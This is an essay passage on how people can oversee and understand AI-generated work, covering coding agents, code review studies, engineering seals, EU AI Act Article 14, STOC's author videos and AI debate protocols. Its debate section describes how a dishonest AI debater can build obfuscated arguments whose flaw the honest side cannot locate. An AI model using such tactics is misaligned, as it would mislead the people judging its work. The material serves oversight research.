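Naur says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people notice this only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur also claims that a new team can never recover the theory from documents alone, and would usually do better to start again. Two cases are weak evidence for such broad claims, but the compiler case does show that a capable team can read good documentation and still miss the point of a design.

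### Who holds the theory of an agent's code

Many programmers now give tasks to *software agents*, AI systems that plan a change, write the code and run it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) points out that Naur was describing a theory that people had and then lost, but perhaps nobody ever formed a theory of the code an agent writes.

The agent may have the theory, since Ryle's standard is about what someone can do, and agents can explain and modify code. But an agent that starts a new session with only the code and some notes is in much the same position as group B. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere. Naur's theory also includes knowledge of the world outside the program, much of which nobody has told the agent. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which draws on a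 roundtable discussion, predicts that agents will hold the knowledge of software engineering and people the knowledge of the organisation. Naur's theory is largely about how those two fit together, so somebody still has to know both.

Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, says a team has *cognitive debt* when nobody on it can confidently explain how a system works or predict what a change will do. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' accounts, teams may not notice the problem until they have to make a change or deal with an incident. Storey's remedy is a tool for building guided tours that link users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. People choose and check what goes into a tour, which should teach the person building it a good deal, but Group B's experience suggests that someone who only follows the tour will learn less.

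### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The study therefore shows what some experienced users do, but not how common each practice is.

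The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits on it, for example by listing files it must not delete. They then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the result. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

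Others used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

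One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with the protein predictors, agreement is weaker evidence the more often the two make the same mistakes.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis explains why a reviewer can go wrong without noticing. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. But when an agent has already produced a change that passes the tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and no immediate failure will reveal this. Spinellis concludes that people need to understand a system better when they work on it with AI than when they work without it.

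### What people learn from code they did not write

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI assistance affects how much programmers learn. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs: a timer that ran alongside other functions, and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

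The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. (The paper calls this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The largest gap was in debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

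Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
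| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first and fourth rows all let the assistant write their code, but those in the first row then asked it questions about the result. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning.

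AI assistance does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

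A reviewer needs to understand a particular program, which a quiz about a library measures only indirectly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) measured this more directly by testing people on websites they had built themselves, with or without a coding agent. Those with an agent did better on the initial task but understood their code less well, and they were no more accurate when they later extended it. They still preferred having the agent. People understood more when the agent had written simpler code, which a team can ask for.

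In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants rated their understanding of generated code only slightly below their understanding of code they had written, and about half reported no difference. Yet in interviews, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. If Spinellis is right that people overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism, a team should ask its reviewers to predict what a change would do rather than ask whether they understand the code.

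### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore scaled the results so that a 68% approval rate counted as 100%.

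Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the original problem. The last two problems are more serious because they are faults in what the program does, and the tests missed them. Code quality also matters to anyone who has to change the program later, as group B's patches showed.

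The agents could not revise their patches in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so current agents may do much better.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is equally correct. Rejecting a correct solution wastes some of a team's time, but it is less dangerous than approving a faulty patch.

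### Two trucks side by side

Tests can miss mistakes. In a simple example from the newsletter Computer Things, a function meant to find the largest number in a list passes its test even though it ignores minus signs. An omission is harder to spot when finding it takes knowledge of something outside the program.

Suppose the highway agency wants a sign on an old bridge to light up when heavy trucks bunch together. Sensors report how far along the bridge each truck is, in whole metres. The agency asks an agent for a function that returns `True` if any two trucks are closer than a given limit, and the agent writes this:

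```python
def too_close(positions, limit):
    ps = sorted(set(positions))
    return any(b - a < limit for a, b in zip(ps, ps[1:]))
```

The function sorts the positions and checks the gap between each truck and the next. It passes all five of the agency's tests, which use a limit of 20 metres.

| Truck positions | Required answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | False | False |
| 10, 80 | False | False |
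| 10, 25 | True | True |
| 80, 10, 25 | True | True |
| 10, 30 | False | False |

The tests run every line of the code, but the function can still fail when two trucks cross side by side. If both are at position 40, Python's `set` removes the repeated value, leaving one position and no gap to check. The function then returns `False`, and the sign stays dark while two trucks load the same stretch of the bridge.

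A reviewer could also find the fault by asking why `set` is there. It may be a mistake, or the agent may have added it because a sensor sometimes reports the same truck twice, in which case deleting it would cause false warnings. The code and tests don't show which is true. Someone has to know that the bridge has two lanes and how the sensors behave, which is the first part of Naur's theory. A programmer who knows both would probably have the sensors send an identifier for each truck and remove repeated identifiers instead of repeated positions.

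### Reading a specification

A formal specification can cover every possible list of trucks instead of five. Formal verification could then prove that the code meets it, much as Lean certified the Riemann proof. But if the specification requires the function to return `True` exactly when two *different* positions are closer than the limit, the faulty code will pass. *AxDafny* (2026), which describes a system that generates verified code, warns that incomplete specifications can create misplaced confidence. The reviewer no longer has to read the code but still has to notice errors in the specification.

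*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers each saw ten short functions and judged an *assertion* for each one. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident either way, and adding plain-English explanations did not help overall.

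Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assertion for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. The assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, the same mistake as in the truck code. Only about 18% of the programmers who saw the function's incorrect assertion recognised the error. People who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123. More experienced programmers were no more accurate. When ten people thought aloud in a follow-up, those who judged an assertion incorrect usually worked through an example that violated it, often to confirm a suspicion they already had.

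In an earlier experiment, reported in *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for describing behaviour over time, such as "between times 470 and 491, *z* stays below 1.69". Participants had to decide whether every plan the rules allowed would win, whether some allowed plan would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. For half of the rule sets, every allowed plan would win, so someone who approved every set without reading it would have scored about 50%.

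People were much better at recognising valid rules than at noticing that a plan could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred rules in indented English to formulas, but were not significantly more accurate with the English versions. The researchers also found 25 papers that claimed such specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

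In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants draw example paths before answering. They had to draw three winning paths that the rules allowed before approving a set of rules, or one losing path before rejecting it. Overall, participants chose the correct one of two possible answers 65% of the time. Those who drew paths scored 66% or 67%, depending on whether they got feedback, and those who drew none scored 62%, but the difference was not significant. Drawing three winning paths may not help much because the rules could still allow a losing one.

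*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a specification *complete* if it allows everything the user wants and *sound* if it allows nothing else. A person has to judge both, as with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but people in these experiments seem to check mainly for completeness.

Newer tools are meant to make the reader's job easier. The system in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) translates a formal specification back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. The translator is given only the formula, because if it also had the request, it might write what the user meant and hide the error. *claimcheck* (2026) measured this effect with AI models as both translator and judge. Giving the translator the requirement lowered the judge's detection rate for faulty specifications by 6 to 9 percentage points.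 A person may still approve the translation too readily, as many did with the indented English.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lets people avoid reading the logic. The program starts with a large set of candidate specifications, possibly millions, and shows the user examples of behaviour to mark as acceptable or not. After each answer, it discards every candidate that conflicts with it. If one candidate counted trucks side by side and another did not, the program could show the agency that case. The agency would have to judge the case but would not need to think of it first. But if every candidate ignored trucks side by side, no example would distinguish them on that point, and the case might never come up.

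### The comparison with libraries and compilers

Programmers have always relied on code they do not understand. Few people who use a compiler could explain how it works, and most programs depend on libraries that the programmers using them have never read. One of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study wanted to treat AI-written code the same way. In this developer's view, nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. When the requirements changed, people would update the tests and have the AI system rewrite all the code.

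This works best when the requirement is complete. A programming language's specification defines what a compiled program must do, and the programmer knows what they wrote. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes specialised languages in which people write a full specification and a verified compiler turns it into correct code. But a request in ordinary English leaves many decisions to the agent, such as what to do with two equal positions. Popular compilers and libraries also have many users who report faults, while a new patch has none.

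Library code and agent-written code also differ in who has to change them. In Naur's example, people could write programs in group A's language without knowing anything about the compiler, but group B needed the theory behind the compiler to extend it. Programmers who use a library are like the people writing programs, because someone else maintains the library. A team that accepts an agent's code into its own product usually has to maintain that code itself. The comparison with a library is therefore fair for a well-specified component that the team will rarely alter, or a prototype it will soon throw away, but much weaker for the program that runs the agency's bridges.

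The team could also leave the changes to agents, as some teams already do. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) gives bugs to an AI system because people cannot understand the code, then reruns the existing tests to check that nothing else has broken. This protects only what the tests cover. If the agency had an agent rewrite `too_close` from scratch, the new version might leave out `set` and still pass the same five tests. The sign would then light up for trucks side by side, and perhaps for a single truck that a sensor reported twice, even though nobody at the agency had decided that it should.

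## Engineers' seals, authors' duties and the EU AI Act

US states expect a particular person to have made the decisions in a bridge's drawings, but not in the code behind its warning sign. A licensed engineer must put a *seal*, a stamp or its digital equivalent, on the final drawings before they go to a client or public agency. The EU has a rule for people who oversee AI systems, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a new one for authors. These rules differ a good deal in what a person must understand and in whether anyone checks.

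### The engineer's seal

Each state makes its own rules about seals. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state licensing boards belong, publishes a template for them. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), the seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had *responsible charge* of it. An engineer has responsible charge only if all of these things happened and there is a record of them:

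- The client brought the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and had input before they were complete.
- The engineer reviewed the final version.
- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

A separate rule bars engineers from sealing work outside their areas of competence.

The four conditions concern control and do not explicitly require understanding. Suppose the highway engineer asked an AI system to design the joint, commented on two drafts, read the final drawing and tightened one tolerance. The file would be complete even if the engineer did not know what the rib was for. The last condition does require understanding in practice, because only someone who understands the joint can tell which changes are necessary. But if the file shows no changes, a reader cannot tell whether the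 joint needed none or the engineer missed one.

Some states require more. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) requires "full professional knowledge of and control" over the work. According to ethics training from NCDOT, the state's transportation department, an engineer who seals a document must be able to answer questions about the decisions behind it and bears the burden of showing responsible charge. This is fairly close to a what-if test, though an engineer may never face one unless somebody complains. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, a requirement that is hard to meet when an AI system chose the rib.

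An AI-designed joint that arrives finished also fails the second condition, since the engineer had no input before it was complete. Under the model rules, an engineer who takes over a design because the original engineer is unavailable, or who adapts a standard plan to a new site, must redo all the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes but not the drafting. The clause doesn't mention AI, but it would be a sensible guide for the highway engineer, who could keep the AI system's drawing but would have to work out independently why it is safe.

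The rules also cover the contractor's drain hole. Anyone who revises a sealed drawing must describe and date the revision. If the original engineer did not make the revision, another engineer must take responsible charge of it and seal it. An engineer is therefore responsible for the hole, but the rules don't guarantee that this engineer knows what the rib does.

### The groundwater case

Licensing boards have mostly applied these rules to AI without changing them. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not ban. North Carolina's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require the engineer to keep responsible charge over all aspects of the work. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) propose a new definition of the seal, as representing that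 the professional is in "responsible control" of the document.

The most detailed reasoning comes from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). In its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to check the drafts but has just retired. A client asks for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to change the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A uses unfamiliar AI software for both, and checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

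The board found Engineer A's work on the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board did not object to using AI for the plans, but it ruled that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them.

The board had considered design software in two earlier rulings. In 1990 it accepted that engineers may seal documents prepared with computer-aided design systems. In 1998 it condemned an engineer who offered construction design services without any experience, relying on a CD-ROM advertised to people who had "never designed a highway before". The board said Engineer A, who knew the field, was not like that engineer, but knowing the field was not enough without applying that knowledge to these particular plans.

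The board compared the AI software to an engineering intern. It said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, consider and challenge the results, and that "the resulting outputs should be understood". This is the most direct demand for understanding in any of these rules, but the board didn't specify how much understanding is enough or how an engineer would show it.

The ruling is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which excludes reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them. Engineer A drafted the report and the plans in much the same way, by giving the software the client's information and then reviewing the result. The board seems to have based its ruling on how thoroughly Engineer A reviewed each document. Its evidence that the review of the plans was inadequate came largely from mistakes the client found. If the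 plans had happened to be correct, the same quick look would still have breached the duty, but probably nobody would have known.

### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The EU AI Act has special rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or grade exams. A program that designs bridge joints is probably not on the list, but a neural network that refuses loans is. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

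- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The first item is about understanding the system, not each output. The third item comes closer to individual outputs, but people can interpret a score correctly without knowing what produced it. For example, a biochemist who knows when to trust a structure predictor's scores would do well by this standard without knowing why any of the proteins binds.

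This makes sense for a loan officer who handles hundreds of applications a week and can't investigate them all. An officer who knows that the network is unreliable for self-employed people knows which refusals to look at again. It is less useful for a single unusual design, because a reviewer who knows only the system's general limits knows roughly how suspicious to be but not where to look. US engineers face both kinds of demand. A rule in the Florida Administrative Register requires the engineer to be satisfied with the engineering itself and to have personal knowledge of the technical abilities of the staff who do the work. The requirement about staff is much like what Article 14 requires about machines.

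A developer could comply with Article 14 by supplying a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and an inspector could check all of these without meeting an overseer. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that appointed someone who understood nothing would therefore be in breach, but the Act sets no exam that would reveal the breach, and the bank's evidence of compliance would mostly be training records.

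Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that current regulations assume people already have the capacity to oversee AI and provide no way to develop it. They propose education in reflection and ethical judgement at every level, which may be worthwhile, but a bank would not learn from it what its loan officers need to know about a particular network. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

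Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council backed postponing it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those for hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

### Twenty minutes on video

Papers submitted to STOC's June 2027 meeting had to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for the key ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties, and describe the video as evidence that the authors themselves understand the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person must give the talk.

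STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone studies it. People who submit such papers would probably be unable to answer basic questions, which would make the conference less useful as a place to learn about new work. The committee also worried about the number of submissions. It expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the STOC website lists 1,665.

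STOC's *Call for Papers* requires proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims, so the video doesn't have to establish that a theorem is true. Reviewers still primarily judge the written paper, but they may reject it solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct theorem can therefore be rejected because its author can't explain it. The Lean community, by contrast, certified the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it. STOC has in effect made Tao's rule of thumb about giving a clear talk a condition of acceptance.

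An author who understood nothing might still pass by rehearsing a script that an AI system wrote for the 20-minute talk. Of the abilities Hills lists, a recorded talk can show that a person can explain the proof in their own words, but not that they can handle new cases. The committee was worried about authors who cannot answer questions, but these rules don't require anyone to question them before the conference, or require reviewers to watch the video.

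Live questions would be a better test, and they would not obviously take too long. Having one member of the 99-person committee watch each video would take each member about six to eight hours. Ten minutes of questions for every paper would take each member under three hours, though finding a suitable expert and a convenient time for 1,665 conversations would be a lot of work. The committee could limit the conversations to papers it was inclined to accept. It describes all the new policies as experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

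### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and co-authors offer a way to compare such rules. According to the summary in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), they hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The person must have the means to intervene (*causal power*); know enough to recognise and reduce risks (*epistemic access*); be in charge of their own actions, and so not exhausted or drunk (*self-control*); and be motivated to do the job properly (*fitting intentions*).

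Sterz and co-authors had AI systems in mind, but the conditions apply fairly naturally to engineers and authors too.

| Condition | Engineer's seal | Article 14 | STOC 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change the design | Power to override or stop the system | Authors can correct or withdraw their paper |
| Epistemic access | Competence in the field; for NSPE, understanding of the output | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits | Ability to explain the main ideas |
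| Self-control | No specific provision | Awareness of automation bias | No specific provision |
| Fitting intentions | Duty to put public safety first, backed by discipline | No specific provision | Authors' names are public |

Article 14 is strongest on causal power and the video rule on epistemic access. None of them does much about tiredness or lack of time, which can make a reviewer ineffective even when every other condition is met. Faas and colleagues gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants knew the subject and could change the marks, but they often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A few of the approaches they preferred, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI system's known weaknesses, depended on knowing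 which answers to check.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The framework extends oversight from the individual overseer to the organisation around them. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a radiologist corrects errors in one patient's report, a developer watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal obligations. Gaube and colleagues call these real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

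At the highway agency, the engineer who seals the joint may have no way of knowing that three earlier joints from the same AI system have cracked in other districts. A colleague who tracks all the joints would know, even if they didn't understand any of them. Dividing the work this way reduces what each person has to understand, provided the colleague tells the engineer about the cracks.

Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which avoids rewarding people merely for keeping complete files. This reduction is much easier to measure for brain scans than for bridges, because a hospital learns within days whether many of the diagnoses were right, while bridges seldom fail.

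### Liability without a test

Regulators could also make somebody responsible without specifying what that person must understand. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The conference banned text generated by language models in 2026, but for 2027 it allows AI-generated content if authors disclose it and remain fully responsible for the work.

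There is a good case for such rules, because whoever is liable for a failure has a reason to gather whatever evidence is worth having. That evidence might be an explanation, 3,000 tests or a check in Lean. A regulator who insisted on an explanation would keep well-tested radio chips off the market and stop programmers from relying on a certified theorem, and would also struggle to find examiners for a new design. Liability leaves the choice of evidence to the person closest to the design, and gives injured people someone to claim against.

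The incentive is weaker when the person responsible would bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose a thorough review of the joint costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of a collapse from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If a collapse would do $50 million of damage, the review prevents $45,000 of damage on average and is worth doing. But if the engineer could lose at most $2 million, the review saves the engineer only $1,800 on average, so an engineer who thought only about money would skip it.

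Liability also works poorly on people who don't realise they have misunderstood something. The programmers who judged assertions about code were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so the threat of damages would not have helped them identify which answers to reconsider. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse arrangement, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to do it. A reviewer with 15 seconds per decision can take the blame for the AI system's mistakes but can prevent few of them.

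US engineering combines liability with tests of general knowledge. Engineers normally have to pass exams to get a licence, and North Carolina's board can order an engineer to retake one as discipline, but these exams don't cover the particular joint in a drawing the engineer seals. Liability alone would probably work well enough for a company that sells radio amplifiers with unexplained designs, because faulty ones come back under warranty and the company can afford to replace them. It would probably work less well for bridges, because a weld may take thirty years to crack and the engineer who sealed the drawing may have retired by then.

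## Debate and critique: judging work one could not produce

An engineer who is liable for a joint still has to find out whether it is safe, but may be unable to follow how the AI system designed it. For a few kinds of problem, not being able to follow the work hardly matters. Suppose an AI system multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, and gives the product as *C*. Repeating the calculation by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the answer.

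The checker picks a random column *r* of a thousand zeros and ones, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, each requiring a million ordinary multiplications. The two sides always match if *C* is correct, but differ for at least half of all possible columns if *C* is wrong anywhere.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the system writes 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the checker detects the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), because the zero removes the column that contains the error. The error shows whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time. Several errors can cancel for some choices of *r*, but never for more than half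 of them.

Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong answer passes them all with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million. If *C* passes, the checker can be almost certain that it is correct without learning anything about how the system found it.

The check works because the requirement is a single exact equation and any error in *C* affects at least half of the possible tests, so the checker needs no assumption about where errors tend to occur. Even a deceptive system could not prepare for an *r* that the checker picks afterwards. Most designs have neither advantage. Nobody can write "this joint is safe" as an equation between matrices, and a flaw in the joint might show up under only one load in ten million.

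### Narrowing a dispute

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* for judging work that has no such equation. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the dispute should narrow until the judge can settle it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up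 which version the server runs.

In theory, a judge can decide a debate by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation by a circuit of logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other either accepts the result or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads about 30 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more for its output and two inputs. The judge can therefore decide the debate by reading about 33 bits, even though no person could read the whole calculation.

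A judge who does this learns whether one gate is right, just as the judge of the program learns which version of a library a server runs. Neither could say what would happen if someone changed the design. The judge trusts the rest of the design because the critic did not object to it, which is good evidence only if the critic would have found any flaw. The proof about circuits assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find one if it existed.

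### Flaws that nobody can locate

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found a way to exploit the limits of real debaters. Their *Debate update* describes how a dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A fast test proves that it has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater denies this by claiming that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater could say which only by learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range in two, nearly every claim the judge checks will be true.

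The honest debater can reply that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge cannot easily tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might learn to distrust arguments about factoring. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct such flawed arguments for every question they had studied, and the arguments looked much like honest ones.

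Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, removes the need to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its argument into subclaims, and an *estimator* estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover picks a subclaim and judges whether its estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimate, but only if the prover got the direction right.

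Suppose a prover offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold, and knows that one is false but not which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. It can then reject the conclusion without finding the flaw. The prover can't find the flaw either, so it has no reliable way to gain by disputing any of the estimates.

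The guarantee depends on several assumptions. An honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim it makes. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so each step can have only a few. The person's judgement at the end has to be right. The argument must also be *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An honest prover with a fragile argument may lose, so the protocol will reject some good designs, but on average a dishonest prover still gains nothing. (An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the co-authors found the error and repaired the proof.)

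*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since given a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic either disputes a subclaim or shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case the other side loses.

One example is a claim that is true if most published papers support it. Suppose an AI system lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of them really do, so the system has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it listed. A critic who checks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry. But if the system lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could make the claim false, and a random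 check would find that entry only one time in 50.

The quarter plays the same role here as the half in Freivalds's check, because a lie that changes the conclusion has to appear in many places. The chance of catching a lie in one debate shrinks when the dispute goes through several levels. With three levels it is 1 in 64, so catching a lie with 99% probability would take about 290 debates. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 items at the bottom of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each step.

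The argument for the bridge joint is fragile. The joint may crack if the rib doesn't divert the force, the casting is unsound or the traffic estimate is wrong. When every step must hold, these protocols save no work compared with checking all the steps. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better on such an argument if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. The engineer could make the argument less fragile by asking for independent evidence, such as a fatigue test that would expose either a bad casting or a rib that doesn't work.

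### Debates in front of people

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an experiment in which judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debates between people helped the judges considerably more than a human adviser did, but debates between AI systems helped no more than an AI adviser did. In other early experiments, debate helped much less when the judge could see the same evidence as the debaters.

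AI debaters have since done better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19. The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people across several conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

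| Experiment | Debaters | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden text, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
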